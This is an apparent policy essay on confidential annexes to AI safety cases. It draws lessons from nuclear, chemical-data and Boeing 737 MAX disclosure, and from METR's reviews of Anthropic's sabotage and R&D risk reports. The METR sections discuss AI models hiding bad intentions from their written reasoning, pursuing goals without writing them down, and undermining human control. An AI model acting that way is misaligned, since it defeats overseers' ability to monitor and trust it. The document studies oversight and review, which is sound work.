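The hypothetical developer has marked the gaps in its public document and puts the removed material in a confidential annex, the part of the safety case that a regulator or reviewer receives but the public doesn't. Of the AI rules in California, New York and the EU, only the EU's code of practice requires a company to send this material to a regulator. Nuclear and chemical companies have filed sensitive information with governments for decades, and outsiders have fought over how much of it they may see.

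### What goes into the annex

An official who opens a 400-page annex needs to know which public statement each page supports. The developer should therefore begin with an index that follows the public text. For the invented case, it might look like this:

| Public text | Place in the annex | What the official finds there |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of item B | Part 1 | Capability results for each task |
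| Redaction E1 | Part 2 | The layers affected, the method and the repair date |
| Claim R1, a delay of at least 90 days | Part 3 | The red team's full records, the measured delay of 95 days, and an estimate of the delay if the list of weaknesses leaked |
| Statement that item F is withheld | Part 4 | Detection thresholds, training examples and the classifiers' error rates |
| Upper limit on response time | Part 5 | A log of every breach, with the times of discovery and repair |
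| None | Part 6 | Evidence that the public version doesn't mention, including evidence against its claims |

Part 6 is there because an official can't ask about evidence without knowing that it exists.

The annex should contain the evidence itself, not just a longer summary. An official needs the red team's records to recalculate the 95 days, and would have to trust the developer's arithmetic if given only the red team's report. The annex should also give the reasoning behind any expert judgement that the public version states only as a conclusion.

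With each new version, the developer should state what has changed in the model, the safeguards, the tests and the list of weaknesses, and which claims each change affects. Otherwise an official may approve an update based on an old description, as American aviation officials did with the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. The developer should also name an engineer who can explain the results and a manager who can restrict the model, and both should be reachable at weekends.

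### Storage rules from the nuclear industry

The developer and the regulator can borrow rules for secure transfer and storage from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC uses the term "safeguards information" for security details that aren't classified but could help someone sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. The current rule, eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, covers the arrival times of armed response forces, which resemble item G, and inspection findings about uncorrected weaknesses, which resemble item E.

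Readers normally must have a reason to know the information and undergo an FBI criminal records check and a background check. They must lock up unattended documents, use computers that unauthorised people can't reach through a network, and encrypt anything they send by email. Paper copies travel in two sealed envelopes, with nothing on the outer one to show what is inside. The first page names the person who decided that the document needed protection, and gives the date. An AI developer should copy that requirement, because it gives the regulator somebody to question about each decision.

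If eight developers file annexes with an AI regulator, it will hold eight lists of open weaknesses, and a single break-in could expose them all. Claim R1 assumes that attackers don't have the list, so such a break-in could make R1 lapse, along with similar claims by the other seven developers. The regulator should store the annexes separately and promise to report any breach to the developers immediately. Officials could also read the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises, but the developer would then control when they had access.

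The NRC gives the public some idea of what it withholds. Its *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC, dba Urenco USA; National Enrichment Facility* (2025), a notice about a uranium plant in New Mexico, lists ten documents and marks three as non-public. People who wanted to challenge the plant's application had ten days to request access to protected material. To see safeguards information, they had to explain why they needed it for a specific objection, show that they or their expert could understand it, supply fingerprints and pay $369 per reader.

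Ten days is very little time for a local group to find a qualified expert, but the AI rules in California, New York and the EU give outside experts no comparable way to apply.

### The Mothers for Peace cases

San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local non-profit group, twice took the NRC to court over a storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The NRC had refused to consider terrorist attacks in its environmental review, partly because, it said, a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security issues.

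In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2006), a federal appeals court held that the NRC couldn't exclude terrorism from its environmental reviews altogether. Secrecy might justify a different procedure, but the NRC still had to consider what outsiders wanted to tell it. *NEPA and terrorism* (Legal Planet, 2009) explains that another appeals court disagreed that year about whether such reviews must cover terrorism, so the 2006 ruling didn't settle the question nationally.

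The NRC's staff then wrote a new assessment. They considered attacks they thought plausible, including a large aircraft crash and a ground assault, and concluded that the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well under 5 rem. They kept the details of the scenarios secret. The group thought the published doses were suspiciously small and inferred that the staff had left out an attack that set fire to the spent fuel and its metal cladding, which could contaminate a wide area. An outside expert reading a redacted AI safety case would have to reason in much the same way, inferring from a surprisingly good result that a test may be missing.

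San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing at which it could see the secret evidence. It argued in its brief that this would protect national security and still let it take part. The NRC refused, saying that sharing the material was too risky even under a protective order.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2011), the court upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing. Neither the environmental law nor the nuclear law required one, so the NRC could decide whether to hold it, even if the group's lawyer and expert had the right security clearances.

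The group did win an order requiring NRC staff to list the documents behind the assessment and index the legal exemptions they had used to withhold them. The group could dispute those exemptions, but using only the index and the public record.

The staff assured the commissioners that they knew about scenarios like the fire and that these didn't change the conclusion. The court accepted this as adequate consideration. But the group couldn't tell whether the staff had calculated the effects of a fire and found them small or had decided that no attacker could start one, and each would have needed a different reply.

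The ruling doesn't apply to AI laws, but it suggests that American courts may let the regulator decide whether to hold closed hearings unless a law requires them. Legislators who want cleared outsiders to argue about an annex should say so in the law.

### Redacted safety reports in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses new reactor designs in stages. The company behind one design, the UK HPR1000, published its submissions except for sensitive nuclear information, export-controlled material and commercial secrets, according to UK HPR1000's *The GDA process*. As UK HPR1000's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* explains, the company decided what to redact, following official guidance, and the public could comment on the documents from the third of four steps. Comments could therefore arrive before the company wrote its final versions.

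The regulators published their findings after each stage, including any concerns. ONR does this for security as well as safety. For example, it published its *Step 2 assessment of Security* (2024) for a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. A regulator can therefore publish its view of security arrangements without disclosing the arrangements.

An AI developer would find this harder to copy than it looks, because a misuse argument is mainly about the safeguards against attackers. Much of a reactor's safety report is about accidents, and readers can study the cooling system or the effects of an earthquake without learning how to defeat the guards. The company also submitted a separate security report. An AI developer's annex would contain a larger share of the important evidence, so the regulator's published findings would have to make up for more of what readers couldn't see.

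### Reading rooms for chemical accident data

American law requires plants that handle large quantities of very dangerous chemicals to estimate how far a hypothetical release would spread and how many people it could affect. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up this programme in the 1990s, it reasoned that regulations alone wouldn't guarantee safety, and that informed neighbours would press companies to do better. It designed the plants' reports so that it could publish them online.

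The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the most damaging target. The EPA posted the reports without the accident estimates, but people could still have requested the full database under freedom of information law. The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) barred such requests for at least a year and required the government to weigh the risks of publication against the benefits.

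The EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) explains their decision, drawing its main evidence for the benefit of publicity from a separate programme that publishes factories' toxic emissions. Factories that the press had named as the worst polluters appeared to have cut their emissions significantly more than others. Critics said that costs and other regulations explained the cuts. The worst polluters may also have had more easy cuts to make, but the EPA found a similar difference among factories with fairly low emissions. This is reasonable evidence that publicity helps, though it doesn't rule out every other cause.

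There was less evidence of risk. Nobody had carried out a successful terrorist attack of this kind in the United States, though the police had stopped two plots. The two agencies didn't try to estimate how many deaths each option would prevent or cause. They restricted the data because a deliberate release could be much worse than most accidents, and because publication would increase that danger immediately, while the safety benefits would take time.

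They kept the less sensitive data online and provided for at least 50 supervised reading rooms. EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) describes the rules for visitors:

- They show photo identification and sign in, and some rooms require an appointment at least three days ahead.
- They read paper copies and may take handwritten notes, but can't photocopy anything.
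- They may see reports on ten plants a month from anywhere in the country, as well as plants that could affect the area where they live or work.

One person reading up on ten plants a month would need 125 years to cover all 15,000. The restrictions were mainly meant to stop anyone from assembling a searchable national database. Local officials could share the same facts about a plant, as long as they didn't use the format of the official reports or database.

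A public reading room would therefore be a poor place for item E, because an attacker needs only one good entry from the list of weaknesses and could memorise it. Reading rooms would better suit a large collection of test results that are harmless individually but useful in bulk.

The rooms don't seem to have worked well for the public either. The EPA later concluded that they were "not realistic avenues" for public access, according to a summary by the consultancy Primatech. People who live near many plants want to compare them, which is difficult with handwritten notes. The rooms still exist, and the EPA has also created an online tool with safety records and other data on nearly 12,000 plants.

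In April 2025 the EPA took the tool down. The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for this on security grounds, as EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reports. The EPA has since proposed making a version of the tool the only official source of this information for the public. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, this version would have no map, and plants would no longer have to answer requests from the public directly.

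EDGI (2026), a group that monitors environmental data, objected that the EPA hadn't backed up its security concerns and that people couldn't properly judge the changes while the tool was offline. In 2000, by contrast, the government published assessments of the risks and benefits and replied to most of the public's comments before permanently restricting anything.

### Relying on one reader

A confidential annex protects secrets by limiting who can read it, so fewer people can find its mistakes. If the regulator is the only reader and misses a flaw, nobody else can correct it. Suppose the regulator has a 60 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, and each of ten outside experts has a 20 per cent chance. If the experts work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because experts share some blind spots and many documents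 never get ten careful readers.

In the second Mothers for Peace case, the NRC argued that confidential filing is enough. It reasoned that officials can consider whatever outsiders send them, senior officials can check the staff's work, and wider disclosure adds risk without improving the decision. A regulator may also be able to order changes, which a critic can't. The argument is persuasive if the regulator is skilled, independent and has enough time. But the EPA originally reasoned that companies may do more than the regulations require when the public is watching, which is a reason for wider disclosure. The EPA's removal of the online tool also shows that a regulator may restrict information at the request of the industry it oversees.

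Giving the annex to a regulator in confidence is still much better than giving it to nobody. To use the annex well, a regulator needs the power to demand missing evidence, and cleared staff who can rerun the delay calculation and design a new test. The AI Office has that power, and the Commission can appoint outside experts if its own staff lack the skill.

The regulator also needs enough staff to review the annexes. Suppose it receives 40 a year and each takes two specialists six weeks to review properly. That is 480 weeks of work, or about 11 full-time specialists working 44 weeks a year, not counting time for investigating incidents or reading updates. With four specialists, each annex would get about a third of the time it needs. These figures are invented, but the AI Office could publish the real ones without helping an attacker.

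The state offices are further behind. Neither California's office nor New York's receives misuse annexes, so they have little reason to hire people who can read them. The chemical programme suggests what can happen when states and localities take on such work without enough money. In 2000, the EPA and the Justice Department found that only about half of the state and local committees holding chemical data had been able to publicise that it was available on request.

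Finally, the regulator should have a duty to publish its own conclusion. The EU code sets duties for companies, so it doesn't oblige the AI Office to do this. "We have reviewed the annex and are satisfied" would tell an outside expert no more than the NRC's staff told Mothers for Peace. A more useful statement might read:

> An outside expert objected that the red team had neglected one type of attack. We checked the test records and found that one tester had tried it for two days, which we considered too little. The developer repeated the test at our request. In the repeated test, the safeguards added 80 days, so the developer has withdrawn the claim of 90.

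The expert would have won the argument without seeing the list of weaknesses, and anyone could recalculate the risk using 80 days.

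## What withheld information did in the Boeing 737 MAX case

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had given the FAA a good deal of information about the software involved in the crashes, but different officials had different parts of it, and some were working from an outdated description.

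The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and test records. Its main findings also match those in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities.

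### What MCAS did

To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing put larger, more efficient engines on a design from the 1960s. The engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

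MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane near the nose that measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down again and again. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

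MCAS was also much weaker at first. The House committee confirms that the original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in high-speed conditions that airline flights don't normally meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

On both crash flights, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crashes had other causes too. The Lion Air sensor was a badly calibrated replacement, and the repair shop or the airline's mechanics could have caught the error.

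### Who knew what

Senior managers at Boeing approved the redesign that made MCAS stronger on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA officials who agreed to this didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee couldn't establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign that morning.

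Boeing had a chance to correct the mistake. According to the company's later admissions, quoted in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023), an employee noticed MCAS "running rampant" at ordinary speeds and wrote, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Boeing then reminded the FAA of the agreement to leave MCAS out. The Justice Department's criminal charge against the company (2021) cites a January 2017 email telling the training group to "Delete MCAS" from its report.

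Boeing settled that charge in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. (A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.) The agreement also records that other Boeing staff had disclosed MCAS's wider role to different FAA officials, who were judging whether the aircraft was fit to fly. One part of the FAA therefore had information that contradicted what Boeing was telling another.

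The officials judging airworthiness didn't have all the information either. From 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speeds. Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. Both accounts may be true, because an engineer who checks a safety assessment may not have been at the briefing or the test flight. By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, and soon afterwards it delegated approval of the safety analyses that covered MCAS.

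| Reader | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| FAA officials who set pilot training | A description of MCAS as acting only far outside normal flight | News of the redesign |
| FAA officials who judged airworthiness | Scattered briefings and test flights, some covering the redesign | An updated analysis, and Boeing's evidence on slow pilot reactions |
| Southwest Airlines | A 2014 presentation on the original MCAS | Later documents that mentioned MCAS at all |
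| Most pilots | A manual without MCAS | Any knowledge that it existed |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | The proposal for the redesign, which this engineer approved | The facts that MCAS used one sensor, could act repeatedly and had defeated a test pilot |

Airlines also had a manual describing an alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert was inoperable on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing learned this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed the alert as critical to safety, although a working one might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor.

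### The test pilot who reacted too slowly

In 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to test what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds, the reaction time that FAA guidance assumes. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", which in aviation normally means the loss of the aircraft and several deaths.

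The engineer who reported these results asked colleagues whether trained pilots who knew about MCAS would react quickly enough. If so, Boeing could rate the failure as "hazardous"; otherwise, it should use the worse rating, "catastrophic". Boeing chose "hazardous". Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never lead to a catastrophe, so the worse rating would have been a strong reason not to rely on one sensor.

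Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but found no record of sending any of them to the FAA. The House committee called this inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share the finding.

The internal documents justified the "hazardous" rating by assuming that pilots had the training to recognise the problem. Boeing justified leaving MCAS out of the manual by saying that it would hardly ever act. The training decision therefore treated MCAS as harmless, even though the safety analysis relied on well-prepared pilots. Boeing thought that pilots' existing training for a runaway stabiliser would be enough, but it hadn't tested how they would cope with the many other warnings that a failed sensor sets off at the same time.

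It is hard to say whether telling pilots about MCAS would have prevented the crashes. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft, and a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't have that information. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add the runaway-stabiliser procedure for such failures to their flight manuals, but the Ethiopian crash happened four months later. Better information probably would have helped, but the aircraft also needed a better design.

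### The documents behind the return to service

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS and proposed new pilot training. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team of safety and flight-test experts that evaluated the redesigned software. The FAA also published a summary of its own review.

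FlyersRights, a passenger group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the main American law on access to government records, arguing that the public should have the information needed to assess the FAA's decision. The FAA found more than 100 relevant documents and withheld or redacted most of them. A district court upheld the withholdings and redactions in 2021. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021) notes that the court considered the documents' importance to the public irrelevant.

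FlyersRights appealed, with support from six aviation safety experts, and lost in June 2023. The legal ground was Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information that the government obtains from somebody outside it. FlyersRights accepted that Boeing customarily kept this information private, but made four arguments for releasing it anyway. Tatel, writing for the appeals court, rejected them all:

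- **Boeing and the FAA had promised openness.** Boeing's chief executive had even promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". The court held that such general statements didn't commit anyone to releasing these particular documents.
- **The FAA had written some of the text itself.** Four documents contained the FAA's comments on Boeing's work. The court held that the FAA could withhold these too, where they would reveal Boeing's information.
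- **The documents were a kind of secret law.** They showed how the FAA had let Boeing prove that it met the regulations. The court replied that Boeing's methods applied only to its own aircraft and bound nobody else.
- **The FAA could have released the harmless parts.** The court accepted that this would leave meaningless fragments. Boeing had argued that even a table of contents could show competitors how it obtained certification.

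The court didn't have to decide whether the aircraft was safe, or whether outside experts might have found something that the FAA had missed.

FlyersRights warned in *Boeing 737 MAX Documents FOIA Oral Argument on Thursday, April 20* that the ruling would affect safety data at every federal agency. That could include an AI regulator, if Congress creates one. An agency could use Exemption 4 to withhold an AI developer's detection thresholds (item F in the invented case), and perhaps the agency's own criticisms of them, without showing that publication would help an attacker.

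The ruling also suggests a remedy, because the FAA agreed with FlyersRights that a company can't expect confidentiality if the government explicitly said beforehand that it would publish the information. An AI regulator could therefore announce, before any developer files an annex, that it will publish its conclusions, its main criticisms and a list of the evidence it used. The announcement would have to be specific, since the FAA's general promises of transparency didn't help FlyersRights in court.

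### How far the comparison with AI holds

Boeing withheld the information for commercial reasons. It wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without training in a full flight simulator. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". The criminal penalty in the Justice Department agreement was $243.6 million, which was Boeing's estimate of what simulator training would have cost.

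Nobody was looking for a way to exploit MCAS, so describing it to pilots would have cost money without helping an attacker. An AI developer has a much better reason to withhold its list of residual weaknesses (item E), because attackers could use it. Pilots had to deal with MCAS when it failed, whereas most readers of an AI safety case don't operate the safeguards. But some of the developer's own staff do, and if a reviewer of flagged conversations doesn't know about a gap, they can't watch for people exploiting it.

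Splitting an argument among readers is dangerous even if everyone is honest. Suppose a regulator asks one official to check the invented developer's claim R1, that the safeguards add at least 90 days to a novice's attempt, and another to check how quickly the developer fixes breaches. The developer fixed every breach within five days during the red team's test, but later raises its published limit for fixes to 15 days. The second official sees the 90-day claim and decides that 15 days is quick enough. The first official, relying on the old test results, accepts the 90 days. With slower repairs, the real delay might be only 50 days, but neither official has a reason to object.

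An outside expert could miss this as well. R1 assumes that the developer keeps to its published limit, whatever it is, so raising the limit doesn't make the claim lapse. The developer should put the number of days in the assumption itself.

### Which practices would have caught the mistake

A one-sentence change notice could have stopped Boeing's emailed request to edit the manual. If every FAA group had learned on 30 March 2016 that MCAS could now move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and act at low speed, the training officials would have had good reason to question the request. Boeing's chief project engineer told the House committee that such a change would require updated certification plans, but nobody updated them for low-speed flight. An AI developer should therefore send notice of each change to everyone who has approved any part of the safety case. The team that made the change shouldn't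 decide who needs to know, because it may not realise which other claims depend on the old version.

FAA staff would probably have caught more if they had had all the information about MCAS. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, report that the joint review found the documents sent to the FAA didn't evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The review team believed the FAA's technical staff would probably have required an "issue paper", a separate document on an unusual feature, if they had fully understood MCAS. The FAA's staff and Boeing produced 88 issue papers for the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS. A reader with all the files could also have noticed that Boeing was describing MCAS differently to different officials, and so caught the deception without relying on the company's honesty.

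The reader of a safety case needs time and the underlying evidence as well as authority. Boeing's chief project engineer was senior enough to approve MCAS but didn't know how it worked. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reports that the FAA had too few specialists on the new design and that they knew too little about the system.

The ten-second result was in Boeing's internal documents, so even a well-informed FAA official wouldn't have seen it. Only a duty to hand over unfavourable evidence, or access to the company's records, would have revealed it. The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to act on its behalf. At least four of them reviewed or received the documents with this result, but the House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. An AI regulator shouldn't assume that giving a developer's staff official duties will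 make them pass on bad news.

An accurate public description of MCAS might well have exposed the problem. Within weeks of the second crash, engineers outside Boeing were publicly criticising the system's reliance on a single sensor. Publishing the certification plans with careful redaction marks wouldn't have been enough, because outside experts would have been reviewing the old, weaker MCAS. Checking that Boeing had followed the rules wouldn't have been enough either. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but no "noncompliances".

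## Having the full argument read under confidentiality agreements

No FAA official read everything that Boeing knew about MCAS. An AI developer can reduce the risk of a similar failure by giving its whole safety case, including the confidential annex, to a cleared reviewer, who must keep the annex secret but can tell the public whether the argument is sound. How useful this is depends on what the developer shows the reviewer and what the agreement lets the reviewer publish. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage is a good first example because METR described the procedure in detail.

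### How METR reviewed the pilot report

The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a small METR team the unredacted draft, along with the proposed redactions and their replacement text. The team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and let METR talk to Apollo Research, another evaluation group, which had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.

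METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities under review. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything its researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous those abilities could be. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

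To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a whole company.

METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had estimated the growth in computing power between models and whether any whistleblower had complained about the report. Anthropic responded on all five, but METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimates, and its only evidence on whistleblowing was Anthropic's statement that there had been no reports of breaches related to sabotage.

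Finally, Anthropic read METR's review before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and wouldn't try to approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, and the review came out on 28 October, almost ten weeks after the start. But an informal understanding is weak protection, since a company might not honor it if the review were more damaging.

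### What the questions changed

The most important correction concerned the model's written reasoning. Opus 4 can write out its thoughts before it answers, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on those thoughts to show that the model wasn't hiding bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first answered in the checklist that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

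Anthropic gave an answer it hadn't checked well enough, then looked again because an outsider questioned it. This could have happened without any dishonesty. Nobody with only the public report could have questioned the answer, because Anthropic's checklist answers are still confidential.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR called an issue significant if it added meaningful uncertainty to a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. Some of the final issues were new, so more changed than the totals suggest. But an outsider can't tell from the totals which criticisms led Anthropic to improve the argument and which ones METR dropped after hearing Anthropic's reply.

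One remaining disagreement was about hidden reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal "instinctively", without writing it down. METR said that Anthropic's confidential answers had contributed to this worry, and that the disagreement slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. Readers who can't see the answers can still learn which claim METR doubted, whether the confidential evidence strengthened or weakened the doubt, and how much the doubt affected METR's confidence.

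### A checklist for the invented case

A reviewer of the invented developer's misuse argument could ask it to confirm that:

- the safeguards in claim R1 run on every account, including those of contractors and customers with exemptions
- no employee, tester or customer has reported a way through that adds less than 90 days to a novice's attempt
- nobody outside the permitted group has opened the list of weaknesses or the detection thresholds
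- the annex includes every red-team result, including those from tests that the developer stopped early

The first item would have been a good question for Anthropic, whose classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations for almost a year. But the person filling in the checklist might have confirmed the assumption in good faith, without knowing about the gap. The reviewer should therefore ask how the developer checked each answer, and test a few independently.

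### Disagreements in 2026

METR's reviews in 2026 show that a cleared reviewer can be blunt. Anthropic argued in its February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the claim because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

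METR took a similar view of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't use that kind of evidence to justify a release, because it only exists after the release. It would also be less reassuring in a misuse case, since the novice in the invented example needs at least 120 days and a few weeks without an incident would reveal very little.

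For both reports, METR published one review of the version it first received and another of the version it expected Anthropic to publish after corrections. It recommended that people read the first review. This is much better than publishing issue counts, because outsiders can see what the criticism changed. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict on the corrected text, the developer gets credit for an argument that the reviewer had to repair.

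Anthropic's August report shows how much a public summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.2.

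METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders therefore learned of a disagreement they could hardly have inferred from the public report.

### More access and less published evidence

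METR wrote that review as part of a much deeper study. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees, compared with one employee for the pilot. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, though results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis.

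Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

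The more closely a reviewer examines a safety case, the more of the evidence is likely to be secret. Secrecy matters less if the evidence is clear, because any competent reviewer would reach the same conclusion. But METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second expert might have interpreted it differently. When evidence is this ambiguous, the developer should let at least two reviewers examine it and reach their conclusions separately.

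### Who decides that a review takes place

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy doesn't require outside review of every heavily redacted report, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review. METR's summaries of its 2026 reviews don't mention a request from the trust, so it isn't clear whether the trust has ever made one. An outside expert who suspects a problem in a misuse chapter has no right to start a review.

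A regular timetable would make a missing review easier to notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from an exercise in which each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which confidential information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to cover whole companies and to be repeatable at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing a new model. A company could still refuse to take part, but outsiders would know that it had dropped out.

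### Contracts that give the developer a veto

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, published in November 2025, includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. One clause requires testers to submit research for written approval before they publish it. Confidential information includes the testers' own work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

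OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. It also says payment never depends on the results. But checking for factual accuracy gives a developer more room to object than checking for secrets, since the developer and the tester may disagree about the facts. And if the contract is confidential, a tester might be unable to tell anyone why the developer blocked its report.

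A veto can also make favourable reviews less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of safety cases are unsound, and that a reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the unsound ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. If a developer hires one reviewer and the review is favourable, the chance that the case is unsound falls to about 9 per cent. Now suppose the developer hires three independent reviewers, publishes any favourable reviews and hides the rest. An unsound case then has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable review (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). If a favourable review is published, the chance that the case is unsound is about 17 per cent.

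There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. But outsiders can't rule it out for any developer unless reviewers are free to say that they were hired. The simplest remedy is for the developer to announce each review when it begins.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before the findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessments.

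| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would be able to detect it. Six people will work on this for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one type. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
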